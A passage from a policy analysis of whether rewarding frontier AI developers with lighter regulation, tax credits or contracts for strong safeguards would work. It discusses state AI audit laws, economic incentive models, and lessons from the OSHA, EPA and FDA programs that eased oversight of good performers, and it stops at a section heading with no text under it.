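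A company that skips the audit also takes some risk. The law prevents a court from holding a company liable solely because it failed to meet one of the standards, but a victim could still cite a missing audit alongside other evidence of carelessness. The Business Software Alliance objected that voluntary audits could become a practical necessity for this reason. It also complained that the law gives weight in court to "identified standards" without defining them. The criticism is fair because McNerney removed the duty to write standards in August but left the reference to them in place. The law also defines a covered AI audit as a check of internal controls, so it is unclear whether an IVO's technical assessment of a model counts as an "audit" under the clause. Courts may have to settle both questions.

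The other benefits are commercial. Fathom expected AI companies to seek verification to gain an advantage over their competitors. A hospital choosing between two models, for example, might well prefer the one that an IVO had examined. But the agency must state prominently that its criteria are not an endorsement of any system, and a good assessment does not reduce the developer's duties under SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

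A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. It sets a deadline of January 1, 2029 for a public registry of AI auditors, after which nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not have financial or business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the registry and refer them to the attorney general.

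The registry addresses industry groups' objection that mandatory audits would rely on an AI auditing profession that barely existed and had no common standards. Legislators had removed audit requirements from several earlier California bills, including SB 53. If they try to require audits again, they will have a list of registered auditors and some rules for them to follow. The two laws of 2026 may therefore be more useful for requiring safety checks than for rewarding them.

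### Rewards and requirements elsewhere

Texas and Colorado wrote narrower protection into their AI laws. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can escape liability for a violation it discovers through its own adversarial testing. It can also escape liability for a violation it finds in an internal review, if it substantially follows a recognized risk-management framework such as the one published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which lawmakers postponed in 2025 before it took effect, gave companies an affirmative defense if they found and cured a violation themselves and otherwise followed such a framework.

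These provisions reward careful companies with protection from the state attorney general, who enforces both laws. Victims can still sue for their injuries under other laws, which avoids the Judiciary Committee's main objection. The laws also reward a company for finding its mistakes, whereas the original SB 813 gave it a reason not to look for them. But following a framework mostly concerns how a company organizes its work. A developer can assign responsibilities, document its risks and review them regularly while its filters remain easy to bypass. Both laws also deal mainly with discrimination and other harmful uses of AI, so they offer little guidance on how to reward protection against catastrophes.

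The Illinois audit law, SB 315, offers no such reward. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has fallen short and how good its internal controls are. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so the largest developers would struggle to avoid these states' rules by staying out of their markets.

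OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. This weakens the argument that developers will accept outside scrutiny only in exchange for legal protection. They may be more willing to accept scrutiny when their main competitors must accept it too, which a voluntary scheme cannot guarantee. Still, OpenAI had backed the separate Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for disasters, so it evidently sees some value in such protection.

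In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It borrows the idea of IVOs but would require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs. The IVO would check whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its safety framework and mitigation of known risks were adequate. The center could refer problems to the attorney general and suspend an IVO that broke the rules. The Assembly committee's summary of the draft mentions no legal protection for developers that do well.

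Under this draft, an outside expert would regularly judge whether Pellam's safeguards were good enough, and a mitigation credit would need that kind of evidence. Congress could later use those judgments to relieve the best developers of some duties, perhaps by requiring one assessment a year instead of two. The current draft, however, would give Pellam no reward for an excellent report beyond avoiding the consequences of a bad one.

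Anthropic proposed a stricter system in the same month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. As with the EU code's rule on acceptable risk, safeguards could determine whether a developer released its model, but going well beyond the standard would earn no further reward.

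## Would the reward draw more money into safeguards?

Mitigation credit would draw new money only from developers that fall short of the required standard and can reach it for less than the credit is worth. Developers that already meet the standard would collect the credit without doing anything new, and those far below it would ignore the offer. Nobody has measured how many frontier AI developers fall into each group, so the argument relies on economic models and what governments have learned from tax incentives.

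### When a developer accepts the offer

A developer that cares only about profit will meet the standard if

S ≥ C − B

where S is the yearly saving from lighter regulation, C is the extra yearly cost of the safeguards, and B is their private benefit, meaning whatever the developer itself gains from being safer. C covers only safeguards that the developer would not otherwise have had. It includes slower releases and missing features as well as salaries and computing. B includes sales to cautious customers and a lower risk of lawsuits.

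If B were as large as the benefit to society, developers would need no credit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several reasons why B is smaller. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they won't pay much more for a safer one. Many of the people a model could harm are not customers. A company that takes extra time over safety may also lose the advantages of being first to market, such as early access to scarce talent and hardware. Some developers will still invest more than the formula predicts, because coming second can also have advantages, such as being able to copy the leader's research, and because the people who run AI companies care about more than profit.

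Suppose a government offers regulatory relief worth $10 million a year to any developer whose safeguards meet a set standard. Pellam, the imaginary developer from earlier examples, falls somewhat short. Its cautious rival Ashby already meets the standard. Another rival, Crane, has spent little on safety and would have to rebuild its monitoring and security from scratch.

| Developer | Extra cost | Private benefit | Net extra cost | Response to a $10 million saving |
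|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | $0 | $0 | $0 | Changes nothing and gains $10 million |
| Pellam | $9 million | $3 million | $6 million | Improves its safeguards and gains $4 million |
| Crane | $30 million | $5 million | $25 million | Would lose $15 million, so it does not apply |

Real developers also differ widely in their current safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. A standard that only the leaders can reach would mostly reward them for what they already do, while the weakest companies, which have the most room to improve, would be the least likely to respond.

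The government could persuade Crane to meet the standard by raising the saving to $25 million, but Ashby and Pellam would then get the larger saving too. It could also lower the standard until Crane could afford to meet it, but Pellam would then have no reason to exceed the lower standard.

### The safety lost from waived duties

If the government paid Ashby the $10 million in cash, the windfall would waste public money. When the government waives duties instead, the public loses some protection, because the waived audits and evaluations would have caught some problems.

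Suppose Pellam's new safeguards remove 8 units of expected harm a year. Ashby and Pellam both qualify, so the government waives duties for two firms. If each waiver adds 3 units of expected harm a year, the two waivers add 6, and expected harm falls by 2 units overall. If each waiver adds 5 units, the two add 10, and expected harm rises by 2. The scheme breaks even at 4 units per firm.

Half of that loss comes from Ashby, which did nothing in return. With four more companies like Ashby, six firms would qualify and only Pellam would improve, so the scheme would break even at just 1.3 units per firm. A credit can therefore do harm even if it persuades some developers to improve and every firm that receives it really meets the standard.

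These totals leave out Ashby and Pellam's combined gain of $14 million, which a government may reasonably count as a benefit. It would then have to decide how much a unit of expected harm is worth in dollars.

The government can limit the loss by choosing which duties to waive, but the duties that cost developers the most often also produce the most information. An outside evaluation, for example, takes expert testers weeks and may uncover a dangerous flaw. Waiving a published summary, which costs little and adds no new information, would be almost harmless, but it would not persuade Pellam to spend a net $6 million.

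### How much is relief worth?

For many duties, $10 million is probably too high an estimate of the saving. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that compliance would cost about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterward for a high-risk system. High-risk systems are a separate class from frontier models, whose duties surely cost more. But if Pellam could save only $1 million a year, it would leave its safeguards unchanged.

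A government that imposes few regulatory duties has little to waive. This is awkward for supporters in the United States. Rewards may be easier to pass there than mandates, but relief from mandates is worth little when there are few of them.

A developer may gain more from releasing a model sooner than from doing less paperwork. If a new model would raise Pellam's $800 million in annual revenue by a fifth, each week of delay costs about $3 million, so permission to skip a three-week evaluation could be worth $9 million. Protection from lawsuits could be worth even more, as the original version of SB 813 showed. The credits most likely to influence developers are therefore those that remove a check before release or limit victims' claims, which are also the riskiest for the public.

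### Pass marks and graded credit

If there is a single pass mark, a developer has no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple case in which a regulator lets companies release any model that reaches a minimum level of safety. Let p be the cost of reaching that level and V the value of releasing the model. A company that spends b gets V − b if b is at least p, and otherwise loses b. Every dollar above p lowers its profit, so it spends exactly p, or nothing if p is more than V. The same reasoning applies when the reward is lighter regulation.

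Manufacturers respond to pass marks. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2018) found that the products they offer in the United States cluster right at the requirement for the ENERGY STAR efficiency label.

Bornstein and colleagues propose adding a contest. The regulator pairs up the models that pass and gives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster review, to the developer of the safer one in each pair. Every developer then spends more than the minimum. If a developer values the premium at v, and F(v) is the share of developers who value it at v or less, its best spending is

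b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz.

If developers' valuations of the premium are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, a developer that values it at v million dollars spends v²/20 million dollars above the minimum. A developer that values it at $10 million therefore spends an extra $5 million, while one that values it at $4 million spends only an extra $800,000. In simulations, the contest raised the safety level of the models by about 20 percent and participation by up to 15 percent compared with a plain pass mark.

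This result depends on the regulator being able to rank models accurately on a single scale of safety, using test data similar to the developers' own. A model that resists biological misuse but often helps with cyberattacks has no obvious place on such a scale. Developers might also dislike a credit that depends on their rivals' performance, since they could not plan for it.

The government could instead offer the credit in steps, such as $5 million for reaching a lower mark, $10 million for the original standard and $14 million for a higher one. Crane would then have a reason to improve if it could reach the lower mark at a net cost of $4 million. Ashby, which would otherwise collect $10 million without improving, would have a reason to reach the higher mark if doing so cost $3 million, because its credit would rise by $4 million. Regulators could grade duties in a similar way by auditing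 developers every one, two or three years depending on their results.

If the reward comes in steps, a developer that would have met the full standard may settle for less. Pellam gains $4 million from meeting the original standard, but if it could reach the lower mark for $500,000, it would gain $4.5 million by stopping there. Finer grades also require more precise measurement. Outside testers broke through Pellam's filters three times in 5,000 attempts. A rival whose filters failed once in 5,000 might be safer or just luckier, and testers would need many more attempts to tell which.

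The best evidence that a pass mark can sometimes work better than graded credit comes from China. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a program that cut a company's income tax rate to 15 percent if its research spending exceeded a set share of its sales. Before 2008, the threshold was 5 percent and the ordinary rate for domestic companies was 33 percent. A reform then lowered the ordinary rate to 25 percent and set thresholds of 3, 4 or 6 percent, depending on company size.

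Companies clustered at the thresholds, and the program raised reported research spending in 2011 by 25 percent among large firms, 17 percent among medium ones and 10 percent among small ones. But other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds, which suggests companies were relabeling ordinary costs as research. Chen and colleagues estimate that such relabeling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research spending.

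They then used their model to compare the program with an ordinary credit that pays a fixed percentage of all research spending. The ordinary credit produced more research per dollar of lost tax when companies had little incentive to relabel. When relabeling was common, a pass mark could do better, because fewer companies applied and the government could audit each of them more closely. An AI regulator with a small staff may face the same choice, because graded credit gives every developer a reason to improve but also gives the regulator more claims to check.

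### Rewards and punishments in a race

The discussion so far has treated each developer as deciding alone, but in practice a developer that takes longer over safety may lose to one that does not. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two developers for a large prize, such as dominance in some area of AI. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money and hold its speed to 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. Both earn some income along the way, and the winner takes the prize. If the winner skipped precautions, a disaster wipes out everything it has earned with probability p. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy pays better.

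If both developers skip precautions, they reach the prize s times as fast but lose it to a disaster with probability p. Both would earn more by taking precautions if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which for s = 1.5 means a disaster risk above 33 percent. But a careless developer that races a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads unless the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent for the same s. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers skip precautions even though all of them would earn more if everyone took them.

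Han and colleagues then let careful developers reward or punish others. A developer can give up some of its own speed to help a careful rival move faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, or to slow a careless one, perhaps by reporting its misconduct. Rewards work only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, developers that give rewards can compete successfully with careless ones once the risk exceeds 44 percent instead of 78 percent. Punishment can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the target.

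When the risk was between 33 and 78 percent, punishment usually reduced carelessness at least as much as rewards did. Rewards were better only when they were both expensive and very efficient. Below 33 percent, effective punishment discouraged fast development that would have benefited developers as a group, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown, and that punishment may be more effective when the risk is clearly high. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into either case, since the chance of a catastrophe is uncertain but the damage could be enormous.

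The model supports mitigation credit only indirectly, because its rewards come from competitors and change a developer's speed rather than its legal duties or costs. The closest equivalent is a waiver that lets a careful developer release an AI system sooner. In the model, few developers give rewards, because those that accept rewards without giving any do better. A government could avoid this problem by providing the rewards itself. But the model has only two levels of care, so it cannot show whether a reward would improve safeguards that are already decent. It also counts a disaster's harm only to the developer that caused it. If Han and colleagues had included harm to the public, precautions would have been worthwhile at risks well below 33 percent.

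Credit also leaves developers with money they can spend on going faster. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. As more companies join the race, each devotes a larger share to speed. Extra resources can make the race safer in some markets, especially those with few competitors, because companies can then pursue both. In a crowded market, Ashby might well spend its $10 million windfall on a faster release.

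Who gets the money may also matter. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarizes a model of subsidized computing, concludes that subsidizing the more safety-conscious developer typically helps if its competitor sees almost no danger. If the two developers' beliefs about the danger are closer, the right choice is unclear.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives increasingly say they cannot safely slow down alone and want outside restraint on the whole field. Voluntary credit cannot restrain the whole field, because Crane can decline it and keep racing. If Pellam expects to lose customers to Crane while improving its safeguards, its net cost may be well above $6 million.

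### When customers buy safety too

Many companies build their products on another developer's model and can add their own safeguards. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* represents this with one provider and several competing customers. For example, travel agencies might use the same language model in chatbots that answer questions about cancellations. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency pays for the mistake, so agencies will pay more for a safer model. The provider decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains over fees with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for travelers.

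In this model, the provider may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full value of that work. The agencies as a group might be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

If the government rewards only the AI provider, the provider's customers may do less safety work themselves. Suppose the customers are agencies that each want 100 units of safety training in their chatbot. The provider supplies 40 and the agency adds 60. If a reward persuades the provider to supply 70, the agency adds only 30 and the chatbot is no safer. The total rises only if the provider supplies more than 100. This suggests judging any mitigation credit by whether it makes the final product safer, as well as the provider's model.

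A subsidy that makes the agencies' own training cheaper would raise their target. If each doubling of training halves the risk of accidents, halving the cost of training raises the target by about 41 percent. When the provider already does all the safety work, the subsidy has to go to the provider instead. Fines raise investment by making accidents more expensive. A minimum standard also raises investment if it is above what companies already do, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market.

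The effect of regulating only one company depends on the details of the economic model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also studies a general-purpose developer and a company that adapts the developer's AI model. Bornstein and colleagues note that, in that setting, regulating only one of them can backfire, whereas regulating both can improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* does not reproduce the backfire, partly because it uses a different formula for the cost of safety.

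*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* does not cover catastrophic risks, which is its most important omission for frontier regulation. It deals with minor errors that more training data can reduce at a predictable rate. A travel agency has good reason to pay to stop its chatbot from misquoting a refund policy, but little reason to pay to make the model refuse questions about pathogens. Because customers spend so little on preventing dangers like that, a reward to the developer is less likely to displace their spending. The paper also assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, and it does not consider lighter duties as a reward. Its finding that subsidies raise both safety and profits therefore applies only to money. A waiver would benefit Pellam much as a subsidy would, but it would also remove a check, and the paper's model does not account for that loss.

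### Arbel's case for positive incentives

Arbel bases the case for a safety tax credit on a comparison with the 1983 credit for research on rare diseases. Large drug companies could always have afforded to study these diseases, but other drugs promised more profit. The credit was meant to change where companies spent their next dollar, and regulators have since approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. A safety credit would likewise matter when a research director at a rich AI laboratory decides which team gets the next engineers or chips.

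This is a better argument than one based on a lack of money, since it explains why even a rich company might respond. The imbalance seems very large. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write in *Racing to Safety* that laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that everyone working on AI safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. If a laboratory spends $5 billion a year on capabilities and a hundredth of that, $50 million, on safety, another $10 million would raise its safety budget by a fifth.

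But the incentive could be weak. The $10 million is only 0.2 percent of what that laboratory spends on capabilities. If its director thinks a cluster of chips could put the company ahead of its rivals, a modest credit will not change the decision. OpenAI's broken promise to its safety team can also be read this way, since the prospect of embarrassment did not make the company keep a public commitment, and a credit would have to be worth more to it than its reputation was.

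The history of rare-disease drugs is only a partial guide. The same act gave companies seven years of exclusive sales for each drug, so the tax credit doesn't explain all the success. Companies could also sell the drugs at a high price, whereas a safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects people who will never pay for it. Arbel recognizes the related problem that competitors can copy a published safety technique for free. One of Arbel's remedies is to let the inventor patent the technique but require the inventor to license it to everyone at a modest price.

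Arbel also thinks companies would compete for prestige. The US government has given the Baldrige Award for quality since 1987. The award carries no cash, and an analysis for the federal standards institute estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs. A presidential medal for AI safety might appeal to researchers who already compete for places on leaderboards. The medal would not waive any duties and would cost almost nothing.

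The most serious objection, as Arbel says, is that a company could pass off ordinary development as safety research. Many safety benchmarks improve as models become more capable, so the two are hard to separate. Arbel replies that companies already invest as much as they want in capabilities and would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes for a modest subsidy. The Chinese evidence makes this reply less convincing, because companies there needed no elaborate scheme and could simply move existing expenses into another category. An AI developer could do the same with reliability work it had planned anyway, and the government would then pay for research without getting any more of it.

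### Could money or contracts do the same job?

Waiving duties raises S in the participation condition. Tax credits lower C and government contracts raise B, so either could also persuade Pellam to participate without removing any audits or evaluations.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed one version, a tax credit, in *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). A developer would get back 25 percent of any increase in its spending on AI security research over the previous year. It would have to publish the findings, with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

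The baseline largely prevents windfalls. If Ashby spends the same amount every year, it gets nothing. But the credit would not persuade Pellam to spend the extra $9 million it needs to. A quarter of that is $2.25 million, so Pellam's net cost would fall from $6 million to $3.75 million, and only in the first year. After that, the higher spending becomes the new baseline and earns no credit. Pellam would do better to cut its spending every other year and raise it again, although a safety program needs steady funding. The duty to publish could also reduce Pellam's private benefit, since Crane could use the results.

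A better design would fix the baseline for several years and offer a larger credit. For Pellam to break even, the credit would have to cover two thirds of its extra $9 million, which would cost taxpayers $6 million a year. The public would gain the full 8 units of safety and lose none to waived duties. That looks better than waivers that add 3 or even 5 units of harm per firm, unless the government would rather accept 6 more units of expected harm than spend $6 million.

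Tax credits have problems that waivers avoid. They usually pay for effort, not results, so Pellam could collect the money even if its new filters did not work. An ordinary credit is worth little to a developer with no taxable profit. Tax officials may also lack the expertise to judge what counts as safety research, as Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, noted in a review of an earlier draft by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan would partly tie payment to results by taking back the tax benefits if a company's AI later caused a serious failure. That would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, but the threat might make developers more careful about what they claimed.

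Government purchasing can reward results more directly. An agency could refuse to buy any model that failed a test of its safeguards, and Pellam would improve its safeguards if it expected federal contracts to add more than $6 million a year to its profit. Companies seem to value such business. According to the Future of Life Institute, several developers that once banned military uses of their models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defense partnerships. Their reversal also shows the danger of relying on a powerful customer, which may care more about what a model can do than about its safeguards. Purchasing also gives no incentive to a developer that sells only to the public.

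Arbel would combine several of these rewards in an "AI Safety Charter". Companies that led on safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, access to government data for safety research and simpler regulatory compliance. Only simpler compliance would lighten any duties, so a government could offer the other rewards first and see how many developers respond.

Waivers would still be useful where the legislature will not spend money, or where a requirement delays developers without giving regulators much information. For example, waiving a full yearly audit for a company whose models and safeguards have barely changed since the last one would save substantial money at little risk. Incident reports are a poor candidate for a waiver because they cost little until something goes wrong, and then regulators need them.

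## Has lighter oversight for good performers worked in other fields?

There is little evidence that it has. Two American agencies, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), relaxed oversight of workplaces that seemed unusually safe or clean, but neither could show that this caused any improvement. A third, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tried to replace part of its review of medical software with an appraisal of the company that made it, but concluded this was impractical under existing law.

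| | OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs | EPA's Performance Track | FDA's Pre-Cert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Since 1982 | 2000–2009 | 2017–2022 |
| Entry test | Safety system, low injury rate and a site visit | Environmental management system, good legal record, community outreach and promises to improve | Appraisal of the company's software practices |
| Relief | No routine inspections | Low priority for inspections, lighter reporting | Shorter product reviews (planned but never granted) |
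| Participants | 2,174 worksites in 2008 | 547 facilities at the end | 9 companies |

### OSHA's injury rates

Under the Voluntary Protection Programs, OSHA stops routine inspections of worksites with exemplary safety systems, but still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the scheme in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). To join, a site must have run a safety system for at least a year, with committed managers, involved workers, hazard analysis and control, and training. It cannot have an open enforcement case or a willful violation in the past three years, and its injury rate must be below its industry's average. Three to five reviewers, some of them volunteers from other member sites, then spend about four days there. OSHA repeats the visit every three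 to five years for sites in the top tier, Star, which includes nearly all members.

The number of member sites doubled between 2003 and 2008, and in 2008 they employed more than 885,000 people. OSHA officials told GAO that members' injury rates averaged about 50 percent below those of their industries, and called this the best measure of the program's success. Arbel uses OSHA's figures to support rewards for AI developers.

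But sites need a below-average rate to join. Suppose half the factories in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have six, so the average is four. If only the safer half can join, the members' rate will be 50 percent below average on the day they join. This is a selection effect, a difference between participants and others that existed before the program.

OSHA replies, in a statement quoted in MSC's *How-To Guide to OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, that most sites do not begin with low injury rates, and that injuries start to fall when a site commits to the program's methods and prepares its application. If that is right, a study that started at admission would miss part of the benefit. But injuries could also fall before admission for other reasons. A factory might apply after an unusually bad year, when its rate would probably have dropped anyway,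 or a new manager might have brought in both the safety drive and the application.

The reported injury rates are also unreliable. GAO took a random sample of 184 member sites and was able to compare the reported rate with the one OSHA's reviewers noted on their visits for 57 percent of them. The two rates differed at 35 percent of those sites. One site had reported no injuries when its true rate was 1.7 per 100 workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the program's injury limits to pressure workers not to report injuries.

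OSHA was slow to act when members got worse. In 2007, 12 percent of sites had at least one three-year average injury and illness rate above their industry's. One of these sites had also been above average in each of the previous four years, yet it kept its Star status. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 member sites. That is not many for a program of this size, but OSHA's response was lenient. It put five of the sites on conditional status for a year, five withdrew, and 17 stayed in the program until their next scheduled review. Investigations of the other three were unfinished. One site remained a Star member after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death there.

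In response to an earlier GAO recommendation, OSHA had hired the polling company Gallup to evaluate the program. Gallup sent a questionnaire to all 834 sites in the federally managed part, and 34 percent completed it. Nobody checked their answers, and the study did not account for other reasons why injuries might have fallen. GAO concluded that the results could not show whether the program worked.

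GAO found that the growth of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs took staff away from enforcement at other workplaces to review applications and manage members, even though exempting safe sites should free inspectors to visit dangerous ones. In August 2009, OSHA's acting head ordered regional offices to improve their oversight (Barab 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). According to *Voluntary Protection Programs*, OSHA's evaluation of the 2021 figures, the agency still relies on members to report their own injury rates each year.

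### How to separate selection from improvement

A lottery would be the most reliable way to find out whether such a program works. Suppose 40 factories qualify, all with about two injuries per 100 workers, and OSHA has time to admit only 20 this year. If it draws lots, the two groups should be alike except for chance differences. Three years later, the members have 1.7 injuries per 100 workers and the factories still waiting have 1.9. The program has prevented 0.2 injuries per 100 workers, or about a tenth of the injuries expected without it. A before-and-after comparison would have put the reduction at 0.3, and a comparison with the industry average of four would have put it at 2.3.

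Agencies may object to random assignment, although economists have used it in experiments on auditors. Researchers could instead match each member with a similar nonmember and follow both for several years, starting before the member applies. Or they could compare sites that barely passed the entry test with sites that barely failed. Matching is less convincing because managers who choose to apply may care more about safety in ways that aren't recorded. Whichever method they use, someone other than the participants has to measure injuries.

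A regulator would also want to know how each part of the arrangement affects injuries. Members put work into their safety systems, which should reduce injuries, and are exempted from routine inspections, which might increase them. OSHA could separate the two effects by continuing to inspect a random half of the new members. If the inspected half had no fewer injuries, the exemption would be harmless.

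OSHA did none of this. GAO found that it had not even compared members' injury rates with those of similar sites outside the program.

### Who joined Performance Track?

EPA modeled Performance Track on OSHA's program. EPA pictured businesses on a bell curve, from habitual offenders to environmental leaders. It hoped that rewarding the leaders would encourage other businesses to catch up and let inspectors spend more time on the worst offenders.

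An applicant to Performance Track needed an environmental management system, a set of procedures for setting environmental goals, checking progress and correcting problems. It also needed a good legal record, contact with its local community, and evidence of past improvements. It had to promise further improvements that the law did not require, most of which it could choose itself. EPA did not visit applicants before admitting them. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) reports that the agency visited fewer than a third of the facilities it admitted over the program's life.

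Members could store hazardous waste two or three times as long as usual, report some air pollution less often and expect fewer routine federal inspections. But state agencies carry out most inspections, and few states agreed to reduce theirs. EPA at one point listed 11 of 57 states and territories as having agreed, and Coglianese and Nash count 15 states that had agreed by September 2006. The main reward was therefore recognition, such as a flag to fly outside the plant and meetings with senior officials.

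For *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), EPA's inspector general examined 40 randomly chosen members of the agency's Performance Track program. Of the 30 that had completed a three-year cycle, only two had met all their commitments. That count overstates how badly they did, because EPA had encouraged members to set goals they might not reach, and the sample had improved by an average of 16 percent on the measures members chose. But members reported only on those measures, so a factory could cut its water use, increase its air pollution and still appear to improve. The inspector general concluded that the improvements could not be attributed to the program.

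Most members in the sample did better than their industries. Of the 27 that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than their sector's average. Of the 35 with inspection records, 22 had no legal compliance problems, while the other 13 did worse than average on at least one compliance measure. The remaining five members, including two chemical plants, had no recent inspections.

Coglianese and Nash used a stricter comparison. They studied five sets of members and similar facilities that had not joined, and ran a large survey of both groups. They found little evidence that members had better environmental records than comparable nonmembers. Members, whom they call extroverts, stood out mainly because they valued government recognition and sought contact with officials and neighbors.

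The two findings are compatible. An industry's average includes its worst polluters, which would never apply, so a member can beat the average without being any cleaner than hundreds of facilities that stayed out. The program may have had a modest effect that Coglianese and Nash could easily have missed with five case studies and a survey. But EPA had promoted the members as top performers for years, and even research it had partly funded could not confirm that they were.

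The program also had only one entry standard, although EPA had planned a second, more demanding tier. Officials could not decide what the second tier should require, and some feared it would imply that existing members were no longer at the top. RAND researchers, cited by Coglianese and Nash, concluded that the missing tier weakened the program because facilities earned benefits by getting in rather than by reaching a particular level of performance.

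### Why did so few facilities join?

Performance Track had 783 member facilities at some point. It had 547 when it closed, and five organizations owned 142 of those, including the Postal Service's 37. EPA had estimated that about 5,000 facilities met at least some of the criteria.

Coglianese and Nash think the program was bound to stay small. An agency that offers larger rewards has to demand more from applicants, if only to protect itself from criticism, and the extra demands discourage applications. StarTrack, an earlier program in EPA's New England office, offered a possible exemption from routine inspections but required yearly audits, which an outsider had to certify every third year. The office wrote to 1,300 potential members, and by 1999 the program had 15 members.

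This is a problem for the economic case for mitigation credit. In the formula S ≥ C − B, the government can attract more developers by raising S, the saving from lighter regulation. But if it then has to ask for more evidence before granting that saving, the developer's extra cost, C, rises too. Proving that its safeguards work might cost an AI developer nearly as much as the duties it would escape.

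Performance Track ended because of a change of administration. In December 2008 Lisa Jackson, whom President-elect Obama was about to nominate to lead EPA, dismissed it in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* as a "window-dressing" program of little value. She began closing it soon after taking office, and EPA formally ended it in May 2009. EPA had no better evidence to defend it with, though such evidence might not have saved it. At least fifteen states were still running similar programs in 2014.

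### Can a regulator judge the company instead of the product?

The FDA normally reviews medical software one product at a time, so a company may have to describe the same development process in every application. The FDA's Pre-Cert program was meant to let the agency review that process once. A company that passed would get a shorter review of each product and, in return, share data on how its products performed in use. Applied Clinical Trials reports that more than 100 companies applied and the FDA chose nine, including Apple. The FDA stopped at nine because agencies need White House approval to collect the same information from ten or more.

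According to the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency used only ordinary reviews to decide whether a product could go on sale. It also prepared mock reviews, which used the company appraisal in place of some of the usual documents, and compared them with the ordinary ones. No company received a shorter review, so the pilot provides no evidence about whether lighter review would have harmed patients.

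Legal limits caused much of the trouble. The only approval route the FDA could use was the one for new types of device, so it had few products to test. Any special rules it wrote for a participant's device would also have applied to equivalent devices from companies it had never appraised. It could not require participants to provide extra data, and the data they volunteered was hard to compare.

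The FDA also began without fixed criteria, to avoid restricting the design too early, and the first appraisals were too vague to support decisions. It eventually collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance, including complaints, software defects and withdrawn updates. Its reviewers could work with a full report, or with a plain statement that a company had passed if they did not have to look further, but short summaries raised more questions than they answered.

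The most useful finding was that information about how a company develops and tests software could apply to several products but, for moderate-risk devices as a group, could not replace checking each product's cybersecurity and clinical performance. Those checks were especially valuable for risky or novel devices. The FDA could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which a company appraisal alone would be enough, and it concluded that it would need new legislation to go further. Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the agency, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves a second attempt with more support from Congress.

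### What carries over to frontier AI

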